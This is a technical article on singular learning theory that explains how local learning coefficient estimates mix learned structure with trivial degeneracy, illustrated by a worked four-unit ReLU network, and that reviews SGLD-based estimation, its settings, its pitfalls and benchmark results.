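# Separating learned structure from trivial degeneracy in learning-coefficient estimates

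## What a learning coefficient counts, and which part of it is trivial

The local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ) describes the shape of a neural network's loss around a particular setting of its weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameters give the same predictions. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks estimate it because a low value means that a large region of nearby weights performs almost as well as the weights that training found. A low value is not always evidence that the network has learned something simple or well organised, though researchers often read it that way. The region is also larger when a hidden unit never switches on, or when one layer's weights can be multiplied by a factor and another's divided by it without changing the network's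 output.

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. A network with d weights is a point in d-dimensional space, and the loss gives each point a height. The resulting surface is the loss landscape, and training ideally ends at a low point on it. This point may be the bottom of a bowl, where any change to the weights raises the loss. In neural networks, it is more often on the floor of a valley, where the weights can change in some directions without changing the loss. This freedom is called degeneracy, and the LLC measures how much of it there is.

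### Volume scaling

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the quantity by volume. Take a minimum w* and a small ball around it. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the LLC and m is a positive integer, the multiplicity. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out and λ is simply the exponent with which the volume shrinks. In terms of information, halving an already small tolerance costs about λ further bits to specify the low-loss region. The loss in this definition is the average over the whole data distribution, so the same weights can have different LLCs on different data.

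Two losses in two parameters show how λ can differ. For w₁² + w₂², the points within tolerance ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the minimum is a cross made of both axes. Within the square |w₁|, |w₂| ≤ 1, the area within tolerance is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. Reducing a small tolerance by a factor of 16 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 16, but shrinks the area around the cross by a factor of only about 2.

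In the classical case, the loss curves upward in every direction from the minimum. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives the volume of such a minimum as roughly ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The amount of curvature affects only the constant factor, so λ is d/2 whether the curvature is steep or gentle. It falls below d/2 only when the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic, or not at all, in some directions.

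That statement holds as the tolerance ε goes to zero, a limit real measurements never reach. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c very small. At large ε, the quartic term mostly determines the volume, and the exponent appears to be 1/4. When ε is well below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates and the exponent is 1/2. A direction can therefore look degenerate at one scale and ordinary at a finer one, which matters when researchers estimate λ by sampling at a finite scale.

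### Relevant directions and flat ones

Suppose r directions at a minimum are quadratic and the other d − r are exactly flat. The region within tolerance ε is an r-dimensional ball of radius proportional to √ε, extended along the flat directions across the whole neighbourhood. Its volume is proportional to ε^(r/2), so λ = r/2. Bushnaq and colleagues write this as ½(N − N_free), where N is the number of parameters and N_free is the number that can vary without effect, so they call 2λ an effective parameter count.

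At some minima, 2λ is larger than the rank of the Hessian. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) uses a splitting lemma to show that the rank is at most 2λ. Near a minimum, a change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of squares, one for each unit of the Hessian's rank, plus a remainder in the other coordinates that has no quadratic part. The rank equals 2λ when the remainder is zero and is smaller otherwise. In one example, a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs computes a map of rank one. At one of its minima, the Hessian has rank 12 while 2λ is 14. The extra 2 comes from fourth-order terms, which involve products of the unused hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so counting the Hessian's zero eigenvalues would overstate the degeneracy there.

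Flat directions obey a rule that needs only a few lines. Let the loss near w* depend on d coordinates u and not at all on one further coordinate t. As the neighbourhood, take a small region for u and an interval of length ℓ for t. A point (u, t) is within tolerance exactly when u is, whatever the value of t, so the new volume is ℓ times the old one:

V_new(ε) = ℓ · V_old(ε)

The factor ℓ goes into the constant c and leaves the exponent unchanged, so a flat direction that splits off in this way increases the number of parameters d by 1 without changing λ. Using a ball instead of the product region also changes only the constant, since the ball fits between two such products.

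The coordinate t can also be a combination of weights. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth and smoothly invertible change of coordinates, because such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. If the loss is flat along some combination of weights, one can therefore make that combination a coordinate and apply the rule.

The shortfall, d/2 − λ, is the amount by which the LLC falls below its value at a nondegenerate minimum. Each flat direction that can be separated from the other parameters adds ½ to the shortfall and lowers the ratio λ/d. If a network with d = 100 and λ = 30 gains 100 idle weights, its computation and λ stay the same, but the shortfall rises from 20 to 70 and the ratio falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Using the shortfall or the ratio to measure structure therefore requires accounting for trivial degeneracy,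 meaning degeneracy that exists whatever the network has learned. A comparison of λ itself between two networks can ignore the trivial directions they share, but it goes wrong when their trivial directions differ, for instance because a unit is idle in only one of them.

### A four-unit network

λ is rarely known exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the only known exact method is resolution of singularities, a construction from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most networks. They also note that deep linear networks are the main large family for which λ is known. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives a formula for many points where the set of optimal parameters is smooth. The following network is at a smooth point, and its λ can be calculated by elementary methods.

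The inputs x = (x₁, x₂) are uniform on the unit square. The network has four hidden units and no biases, and its output is the sum of aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The loss is the mean squared error against the target |x₁ − x₂|. Each unit has two incoming weights wᵢ and one outgoing weight aᵢ, so the network has d = 12 parameters. The weights are as follows.

| Unit | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | State |
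|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | live |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 1 | live |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | 1 | dead: outputs zero on the whole square |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | disconnected: fires, but passes nothing on |

Units 1 and 2 compute the target exactly, one on each side of the diagonal, and the loss is zero. Any other parameters with zero loss therefore give the same outputs. If a network still makes errors, other parameters can have the same loss but give different outputs. A behavioural loss avoids this by comparing outputs with those of the original network, so it is zero only when the outputs match.

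A live unit has three weights, but only the product u = a·w affects the output, because a·ReLU(w·x) equals ReLU(u·x) for any positive a. With u and a as coordinates, the output depends on the two components of u and not on a. The dead unit stays dead as long as neither of its incoming weights becomes positive, so within that region all three of its weights can vary without changing the output. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) states the general rule that a unit can be removed from the calculation if its output is zero on all inputs throughout a neighbourhood of the parameter. Her example has a unit with the same incoming weights and a bias of −1.

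When a₄ is zero, unit 4's incoming weights w₄ have no effect. But moving a₄ away from zero adds a₄ ReLU(w₄·x) to the output, which raises the loss.

Five quantities can still change the output to first order: the two components of u₁, the two of u₂, and a₄. They change it by multiples of five functions: x₁ and x₂ below the diagonal, x₁ and x₂ above it, and ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). These functions are linearly independent, so every direction in these five quantities changes the output to first order. The first four are clearly independent of each other. The fifth is linear below the diagonal, but above it has a crease along x₂ = 2x₁ that no combination of the others can reproduce. Its squared distance from their span is 1/192.

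So to leading order the loss is a positive quadratic form in five variables. Shifting the boundary of a live unit alters the loss only at third order, because the shift matters only on a thin sliver of the square. A slight turn of w₄ multiplies the effect of a₄ by a factor close to 1. In a small enough neighbourhood the loss therefore lies between two positive multiples of q = |δu₁|² + |δu₂|² + a₄², where δ denotes the change from the original value. V(ε) then lies between two positive multiples of ε^(5/2), so λ = 5/2. Aoyagi bounds polynomial error functions in the same way. Her formula for linear networks is a partial check on this value. It gives 1 for a single hidden unit with two inputs and one output, hence 2 for the two live units, and a₄ adds the remaining ½.

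The shortfall is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. Rescaling the two live units accounts for 1, the dead unit for 1.5, and the incoming weights of the disconnected unit for 1.

The same argument gives λ for some related networks. In the last row below, all four units are live, each has its own boundary crossing the square, and the target is the function that network computes.

| Network | d | λ | d/2 − λ | λ/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
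| Units 1 and 2 only | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Units 1, 2 and the dead unit | 9 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| All four units as defined | 12 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.21 |
| Four live units, distinct boundaries | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |

The first three networks compute the same function. Adding the dead unit leaves λ at 2, as the rule for flat directions requires, but more than doubles the shortfall. Adding the disconnected unit raises λ by ½, even though the unit contributes nothing to the output, because changing its outgoing weight would change the loss.

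The word "local" also matters for unit 4. With a₄ at zero, moving the unit's incoming weights from (2, −1) to (−1, −1) never changes the loss. At the end of that path the unit is dead as well as disconnected, a₄ has become free, and λ is 2. The definition Hitchcock and Hoogland use excludes such points by requiring that the neighbourhood contain no equally good parameter with a lower λ than the one under study.

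Watanabe's theorems assume that the loss is analytic (equal to its power series near every point), which guarantees a well-defined rational exponent. ReLU has a corner at zero, so ReLU networks may not satisfy this assumption. Lau and colleagues point out that the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. For the four-unit network, the sandwich argument is enough, because the volume definition does not require an analytic loss. There is no such argument for larger ReLU networks. Muta and Imaizumi compared estimated LLCs with Hessian eigenvalues for networks set to compute the zero function. The bound on the rank held roughly with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, but their ReLU results did not clearly support it. Because the LLCs were estimated, estimator error could explain the ReLU results as easily as the lack of analyticity.

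### Kinds of degeneracy

Degeneracies differ in what they depend on, and the four-unit network has several kinds.

Some degeneracies, called generic symmetries, come with the architecture and exist at every, or almost every, setting of the weights. In a fully connected ReLU layer, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one continuous positive scaling factor per hidden unit, plus the permutations that relabel the units. Only the scaling factors create flat directions, since permutations produce separate copies of a minimum elsewhere in the landscape and do not change the exponent at any of them. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a larger generic freedom. An attention head, the part that moves information between positions in a text, has value and output matrices that act only through their product.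 Bushnaq and colleagues count d_head² free directions per head from this, where d_head is the head's internal width.

Other degeneracies hold for any data but only at particular weights. For example, unit 4's incoming weights are free because a₄ is zero. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) shows that ReLU networks have only scaling and permutation symmetries at some parameter settings and additional hidden symmetries at others. Its experiments on networks at initialization suggest that the chance of having no hidden symmetry falls towards zero with depth and rises towards one with width and input dimension. These networks were untrained, so a degeneracy beyond rescaling is not necessarily learned. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes further redundancies that arise from composing layers and that no symmetry within a single layer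 explains, so a layer-by-layer list of symmetries will miss some.

The data can also leave weights free to vary without changing the loss. If a pixel is black in every image, changing the weights leading out of it has no effect, whether or not the network is trained. More generally, Bushnaq and colleagues show that each linear dependence among a layer's activations over the data frees as many weights as the next layer has units. The dead unit is partly an example of this, since its weights would make it fire on negative inputs and it stays off only because inputs are restricted to the unit square. It depends on both weights and data, so these kinds of degeneracy overlap.

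Interpretability researchers are interested in the degeneracy that arises from the computation training produced. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one form, in which ReLU units are synchronized, meaning they switch on for exactly the same inputs. We can mix the weights of synchronized units and undo the mixing in the next layer without changing the network's output. A block of s synchronized units has s² free directions, provided the incoming weight matrix has full rank. Of these, s are the ordinary rescalings, and the other s² − s are structural because they exist only when units switch together. Three synchronized units therefore have nine free directions, six of them structural. Linear dependence among a layer's activations can also be structural, if training compressed a layer that the data would otherwise have filled, so the same mathematical condition can be trivial in one network and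 learned in another.

### Where the line is disputed

A unit that has died in training is hard to classify. One can regard its death as an accident in which an oversized gradient step pushes the weights to a point where the unit never fires, so its gradient is zero on all the data and it cannot recover. On that view, the dead unit's share of the shortfall gives no information about how the network computes |x₁ − x₂|.

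The other view is that the unit's death is a simplification, because the target needs two units and a network given four has ended up using two. Singular learning theory predicts this sort of preference, at least for Bayesian learning, because among equally accurate solutions, those with lower λ occupy more volume at small tolerances and so receive more of the posterior probability. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in most training runs, pushes in a similar direction. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that it drives weights with no effect on the output towards zero. A zero outgoing weight may therefore be a sign that training discarded a unit, and a measure of learned simplicity should reflect that.

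λ cannot decide between these accounts, because it is a function of the weights, the data and the loss, and not of the route by which the weights got there. Suppose unit 3 was dead at initialization in one run and died halfway through another, and both runs end at the weights above. Both have λ = 5/2. Telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as saved copies of the weights from earlier in training.

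A low λ also does not show that the function itself is simple. In reply to a criticism by Joar Skalse, Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single parameter w that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity and f₂ a random lookup table. The lookup table has the lower λ, 1/16 compared with 1/2 for the identity. λ can also vary when the function is fixed. For a three-layer linear network with 5 inputs, hidden layers of 3 and 2 units and one output, all set to output zero, Muta and Imaizumi's formulas give λ = 1, 3/2 or 5/2 depending on whether the last, middle or first weight matrix is zero, although none of these networks has learned more than another. Lau and colleagues accept that the LLC measures complexity for a particular model and not of the task, though they think the two may be closer in realistic networks than such constructions suggest.

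Whoever makes the measurement therefore has some choice about which degeneracy to call trivial. In the four-unit network, this choice affects 1.5 of the shortfall of 3.5. The other 2 comes from four generic directions, one for each unit's rescaling freedom, which every account treats as trivial. The idle units have this freedom too, where it lies inside the flat directions already counted. Of the disputed 1.5, 1 comes from the dead unit and ½ from the disconnected one. This 1.5 is also the difference between λ = 4 for the network with four live units and λ = 5/2 for this one. Comparing λ directly therefore avoids the generic symmetries but leaves all of the disputed part in the result.

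## Getting an estimate that can be trusted

A short calculation gives λ = 5/2 for the four-unit network, but most networks can't be solved this way. Researchers instead estimate λ by sampling points near the trained weights, favouring those with low loss, and converting the average rise in loss into a value of λ. The estimate depends on the sampler's settings as well as on the network, and with poorly chosen settings it can be a small fraction of the true value.

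### The estimator and its sampler

Lau and colleagues define the estimate as

λ̂ = nβ · (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

where L_n is the average loss over n data points and w* is the set of weights under study. The average E runs over a localized posterior, a probability distribution over nearby weights with density

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favours weights with low loss, and the effective sample weight nβ (sample size n times inverse temperature β) controls its strength. The second term penalises distance from w*, and the localization strength γ scales the penalty.

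The factor nβ comes from how volume scales near a minimum. When the multiplicity is 1, the volume of points with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting these points by exp(−nβε) gives the excess loss a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. The variance of nβ times the excess loss is also λ.

This argument leaves out the pull towards w*. Hitchcock and Hoogland restate a theorem of Watanabe's that the estimator is asymptotically unbiased if β shrinks as 1/log n and sampling stays inside a bounded neighbourhood. The pull makes distant points less likely but does not exclude them, so the theorem does not cover the estimator with the pull. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this version also converges to λ under suitable conditions on γ, and leave the proof to later work.

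Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws approximate samples from the localized posterior. Starting at w*, it repeats the update

Δw = (η/2) · [−nβ · ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] + √η · ξ

where η is the step size, L_B is the loss on a random minibatch of data and ξ is a vector of standard normal noise. Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training. The average of the minibatch losses along the chain, after an initial stretch, stands in for E[L_n(w)].

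### A soft threshold on curvature

Suppose the loss rises from w* as ½hx² along some direction, where h is the curvature and x the distance moved. The localized posterior for x is then proportional to exp(−½(nβh + γ)x²), a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average rise in loss is ½h times this variance. Multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

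A direction with nβh far above γ contributes ½, as it does to λ, and a flat direction contributes nothing. At h = γ/(nβ) the contribution is ¼, and h has to grow 81-fold to raise the contribution from 10% to 90% of its full value. The estimator therefore counts the directions whose curvature exceeds a soft threshold of γ/(nβ). It does not compute the limit ε → 0, in which every direction with positive curvature counts fully.

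In the four-unit network, the Hessian has five nonzero eigenvalues: 1.97, 0.75, 0.114, 0.083 and 0.0029. The last is small because the live units can nearly cancel the effect of a change in unit 4's outgoing weight. With γ = 100, the five contributions add up as follows.

| nβ | Threshold γ/(nβ) | Estimate (true λ = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 10³ | 0.1 | 1.42 |
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 2.01 |
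| 10⁵ | 0.001 | 2.36 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0001 | 2.48 |

At nβ = 10⁴, the estimate happens to match λ = 2, the correct value for a network without unit 4. The error can't be detected from that run alone, only by finding that a larger nβ gives a larger estimate.

The formula holds for a quadratic loss, and the estimate can converge more slowly for other losses. For example, the loss u²v² has λ = ½ with multiplicity 2, but direct integration with nβ = 10⁴ and γ = ¼ gives an expected estimate of 0.43. The gap between the expected estimate and λ shrinks only about as fast as 1/log(nβ).

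### Choosing the settings

Lau and colleagues regard the step size as the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain stays close to w* and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical error pushes the estimate up or makes the chain diverge. For a quadratic loss, a finite step size η inflates a direction's contribution by a factor of 1/(1 − ηk/4), where k = nβh + γ. The chain diverges once ηk reaches 4, so the steepest direction limits the step size.

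To check the step size, Lau and colleagues use the acceptance probability of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a related sampler that rejects some steps to correct numerical error. They compute this probability on perhaps one step in twenty, without rejecting any steps, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. They advise increasing the step size if the average is below that range and considering a decrease if it is above. This appears to be backwards, because low acceptance indicates numerical error, which smaller steps reduce.

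The localization strength γ has to keep the chain near w* without hiding real curvature. Along a flat direction, the chain spreads with a standard deviation of 1/√γ. In the four-unit network, γ = 1 lets the dead unit's incoming weights of −1 drift by about 1, which is enough to switch the unit on. With γ = 100, they drift by about 0.1 and the unit stays dead. When chains diverge or fall into regions of lower loss, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and adjusting the step size instead, because a large γ can overwhelm the gradient of the loss.

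They nevertheless used γ = 100 for a small transformer with 3.4 million weights, with β = 1/log(100). If n was also 100, nβ was about 22 and the threshold about 4.6. The estimates were stable over ten training runs and were a tiny fraction of the number of weights. A threshold that high would produce a low estimate for many networks, and agreement between runs would not reveal this. A better check is to repeat the estimate at several values of γ. If the estimate rises whenever γ falls, the pull is probably still suppressing some directions.

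Anyone copying a published γ should also check how the paper defines it. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) omits the factor of ½ from the penalty, although its update rule matches the one above.

The theoretically recommended β is 1/log n, which makes nβ about 8,700 for a hundred thousand data points and 72,000 for a million. A larger nβ lowers the threshold, but it also makes every direction steeper for the sampler, so the step size has to shrink roughly in proportion. One can raise nβ with γ fixed until the estimate levels off, as in the table. The units of the loss also matter, because halving the loss halves every curvature, so the same nβ and γ give a different estimate even though λ has not changed.

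Running several chains shows how much of the result is sampling noise. Because nβ times the excess loss has variance λ, N independent draws give a standard error of about √(λ/N). With 100 draws, this is 0.16 when λ = 2.5 and 3.2 when λ = 1,000, so the relative error is much smaller for large networks. However, successive SGLD steps are strongly correlated, so a long chain may contain few independent draws. Running more chains also doesn't reduce the error from the randomness of the dataset. This error is of order √(λ/(2 log n)) in the expansion that Lau and colleagues give, or about 0.3 for λ = 2.5 and n = 10⁵. It is absent when the labels have no noise, as in the four-unit network's data.

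Burn-in is the initial part of a chain that we leave out of the average. Every chain starts at w* with zero excess loss, so including the early steps lowers the estimate. On a quadratic loss, a direction's contribution after T steps has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−ηkT) of its final value, so the shallowest directions take longest. For the four-unit network with nβ = 10⁶ and γ = 100, a step size of 10⁻⁷ inflates the steepest direction's contribution by 5%. At that step size, the shallowest direction that matters needs about 15,000 steps to come within 1% of its final value. Lau and colleagues advise waiting until the loss trace is flat, because the estimate can be much too low even when the trace is rising only slowly. Chains that start at the same w* and stop too early will all give low estimates, so agreement between them doesn't show that they ran long enough.

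A short chain has much the same effect as a high threshold. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset, and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. Most of these estimates used γ = 1, a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 steps. With n = 50,000, the threshold γ/(nβ) was only 0.0002, but by the formula above, directions with curvature below about 0.25 would have reached less than half their final contribution by the end of the chain. The lower estimates could therefore reflect gentler curvature as well as greater degeneracy. Lau and colleagues compare these values only between networks that share the same settings, and do not treat them as absolute.

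### Rescaled weights

λ stays the same when one weight grows and another shrinks to compensate, but the estimate may not. Take the loss ½(ab − 1)², which is zero along the curve ab = 1. Since only the product ab matters, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function. At each of them, one direction runs along the curve and is flat, while the other crosses it with curvature a² + b², so λ = ½ at both. The curvature is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

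With nβ = 10 and γ = 100, the quadratic approximation gives

- at (1, 1): ½ · 20/120 ≈ 0.08
- at (10, 0.1): ½ · 1000.1/1100.1 ≈ 0.45

The threshold is 10 in this case, and rescaling moves the curvature across it. With nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 1, both estimates are within 0.0001 of ½.

Furman and Lau report that rescaling the weights of small ReLU networks did not change their learning-coefficient estimates beyond sampling error. They multiplied the weights of one layer by a factor, divided those of the next layer by the same factor, and varied the factor over eight orders of magnitude. Without preconditioning, the sampler would have needed impractically small steps, so they used a preconditioning matrix to give each weight its own step size and noise level. They set this matrix by hand from the known rescaling factor.

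Whether this invariance holds in general depends on γ. Unit 1 of the four-unit network, taken alone, has curvatures 0.75 and 0.083. With nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 100, it contributes 0.94 to the estimate, against a true value of 1. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the curvatures to 16.7 and 0.0025 and lowers the contribution to 0.60. For a large factor c, the smaller curvature is about 1/(4c²), so a factor of 10⁴ reduces it to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. Even with a million data points, γ would have to be well below 0.0002 for that direction to contribute fully.

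Furman and Lau do not report γ or n for their rescaling test. The preconditioner could not by itself have removed the effect of a strong pull, because it changes how fast the chain moves but not its target distribution. If γ was negligible, their result is expected, because each preconditioned step from the rescaled weights is a rescaled copy of a step from the original weights, and the chain passes through the same losses. Their finding therefore applies when the pull is negligible and the preconditioner matches the rescaling. In practice nobody knows the right rescaling in advance, and Furman and Lau note that the sampler would have to learn the preconditioner. At settings such as nβ = 10 and γ = 100, two networks that compute the same function can get different estimates if their weights are scaled differently.

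### Away from a minimum

The estimator measures losses relative to L_n(w*), which makes sense only if no nearby point has a lower loss. If w* lies on a slope, the chain drifts downhill and the average loss can fall below L_n(w*). In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates the estimate for the extreme case where the loss is exactly linear near w*, with gradient g. The result is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is negative and unrelated to degeneracy.

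When the loss also curves upward and the pull is weak, the estimate is too low by about nβ times the gap between the loss at w* and the loss at the bottom of the valley. A large nβ, which is needed to meet the threshold, makes this error larger. For example, raising unit 1's outgoing weight in the four-unit network from 1 to 1.1 increases the loss by only 1/1,200, but with nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 100, the estimate falls from 2.0 to about −6.3. A negative estimate is obviously wrong, but if the gap were a tenth as large, the estimate would be about 1.2, which looks reasonable.

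Noise in L_n(w*) similarly distorts the estimate, since an error of 0.001 shifts the estimate by 10 when nβ is 10⁴. Lau and colleagues compute L_n(w*) over the whole dataset, whereas Hitchcock and Hoogland use the first minibatch.

Training with a penalty on large weights also leaves a network away from a minimum of the unpenalised loss. Lau and colleagues found that ResNet18 networks trained with a stronger penalty had lower estimates, but they left the penalty out of the loss when sampling. Some of the decrease may therefore come from the slope of the unpenalised loss at w*. They also removed negative estimates and diverging chains from their ResNet18 results by hand. Such cases were rare, but removing them does not correct estimates that are positive and too low.

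Lau and colleagues suggest correcting negative estimates with smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull toward the checkpoint. They warn that smaller steps and shorter chains can leave the neighbourhood underexplored, and that too strong a pull makes the sampler insensitive to the local shape of the loss. In one experiment, Furman and Lau instead used a behavioural loss, which replaces the labels with the network's own outputs and so makes any checkpoint a minimum.

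### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks multiply the input by a series of weight matrices, with no nonlinearity in between. They are the main test of the estimator at scale because their λ is known. Furman and Lau generated random networks of six sizes, from about a thousand to 100 million weights, with 54 to 100 networks of each size. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and reduced the rank of about half the matrices. They used each network to label its own dataset of 10⁵ or 10⁶ inputs. They set γ to 1 and ran 10,000 steps for the smaller networks and 50,000 for the larger ones, discarding the first 90% of steps. The step size fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ as network size increased.

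The estimates followed the theoretical values closely over the whole range, both at exact solutions and after 50,000 training steps. This supports reading them as absolute values in linear networks with well-tuned settings, although two features of the test made agreement easier. First, the inputs ranged from −10 to 10, which makes every curvature about 33 times what unit-variance inputs would give and so helps keep the curvatures above the threshold. Second, the theoretical value was the smallest λ among all optimal parameters. As Hitchcock and Hoogland point out, this is only a lower bound on λ for a randomly chosen optimal parameter, so an estimate could match it and still be too low.

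Furman and Lau do not claim the same accuracy for nonlinear networks, where theoretical values are lacking. For a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, they compared SGLD with MALA, which uses the full dataset at every step. The two agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points, so SGLD's use of minibatches seems to have done little harm, but this agreement does not show whether either method found the true λ.

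Hitchcock and Hoogland built their 2025 benchmark to remove the uncertainty about the lower bound. They generated solutions of deep linear networks for which λ can be computed exactly. Some are "special" points, where λ is as low as the task allows, and others are "generic" points, which are usually less degenerate. They compared plain SGLD with four alternatives. Two, based on the RMSProp and Adam optimizers, adapt the step for each weight to recent gradients. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum. Each test covered 100 networks, with γ = 1, a million data points and 50,000 steps, of which the first 90% were burn-in.

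At special points in networks of 100,000 to 100 million weights, every sampler reached an average error near zero at some step size, but with plain SGLD, many chains were already diverging at that step size. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and their errors varied less, though their advantage was less clear in the smallest networks. RMSProp also made a bad step size easier to notice, because its estimates jumped far above d/2, the theoretical maximum.

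The results at generic points are less reassuring. Hitchcock and Hoogland could test generic points only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because computing the exact λ takes too much computation in larger ones. At the best step size, plain SGLD was accurate at generic points but too low at special ones. RMSProp and Adam were systematically too high at generic points, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain, and at most mildly too high at special ones. With all three, the estimated difference between a more and a less degenerate point is therefore too large. SGHMC and SGNHT did best across both kinds of point at this size.

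The order of the estimates was more reliable than their absolute values. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often the estimates ranked a pair of networks correctly. With RMSProp and Adam, the estimates ranked pairs correctly even at step sizes too small to give accurate values. Networks in the same size class varied in depth and width, so many pairs probably had very different λ. The result supports ranking networks by λ when the settings are the same and the differences are large, but gives less support for ranking two similar networks whose estimates are close.

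Linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their λ is always half the codimension of the solution set (the number of parameters minus the set's dimension). In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For example, the loss w⁴ has a solution set of codimension 1 but λ = ¼. There is also no general proof that SGLD converges. Existing guarantees assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, but the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N.

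Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated λ for individual attention heads of a four-layer transformer over the course of training. RMSProp gave consistent curves and returned invalid numbers when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning. No true values exist for these heads, so this experiment can only establish consistency.

### Removing minibatch noise from variance-based probes

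Estimating λ from the variance of the loss instead of its mean avoids relying on L_n(w*). Since nβ times the excess loss has variance λ, (nβ)² · Var[L_n(w)] also estimates λ, and adding a constant to the loss does not change this estimate. Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 and proved that it converges to λ under the usual assumptions of singular learning theory. At finite nβ, it gives shallow directions less weight than the mean-based estimator does. A direction of curvature h contributes ½ · (nβh/(nβh + γ))², so the estimate for the four-unit network with nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 100 is 1.83 instead of 2.01.

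Minibatches further complicate this approach because the measured loss varies with the data in each minibatch as well as with the weights, and the factor (nβ)² amplifies both sources of variance. Cai separates the two by evaluating several fresh minibatches at each sampled set of weights. The spread among these evaluations estimates the minibatch noise, which Cai subtracts from the total variance. The result is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the loss along the path the chain took. The method does not correct a chain that has sampled the wrong region, and the extra evaluations require more compute.

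Cai applied the method to five training runs of a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At epoch 40, the estimated minibatch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. The uncorrected variance fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in every run, while the corrected value dipped in mid-training and then rose. Across four localization strengths, 19 of the 20 combinations of run and strength showed both the early drop and the late rise.

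The pattern is therefore reproducible in this setting, but it may not be a pattern in λ. For the linear loss that makes the mean-based estimate negative, the variance-based estimate is +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, so a slope raises it even without curvature. The late rise could come from a change in slope, curvature or both. Cai therefore treats values at unfinished checkpoints as diagnostics tied to a particular γ. They don't justify an absolute value of λ or a ranking of checkpoints by λ.

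## Removing known symmetries

Even with a perfect estimate of λ, the shortfall d/2 − λ combines the effects of what the network learned with those its architecture guarantees. In the four-unit network, the freedom to rescale each unit accounts for 2 of the shortfall of 3.5, and would do so after any training run that left each unit with some nonzero weight. One can calculate this part from the architecture, without sampling, and remove it. Removing it lowers d, and therefore the upper bound d/2 against which one judges λ. It does not lower λ, although descriptions of the method sometimes suggest otherwise.

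### An inventory with dimensions

Most generic symmetries arise where one weight matrix feeds into another. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) groups them by the function between the two matrices. A linear network has no such function, so one can multiply the first matrix by any invertible h × h matrix and the second by its inverse without changing the network's output, where h is the width of the layer in between. An invertible h × h matrix has h² free entries, so this symmetry has dimension h². ReLU allows only a positive rescaling of each unit, which reduces the dimension to h. Tanh allows only sign flips, which have dimension 0.

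An attention head contains two linear pairs. In a model of width D with heads of width k, the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, are both D × k, and the attention scores depend on them only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. The value and output matrices also act only through their product. Each product is unchanged by an invertible k × k change of basis between its two matrices, so a head has 2k² removable dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues' count of k² covers only the value-output product.

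| Component | Change that leaves the output the same | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
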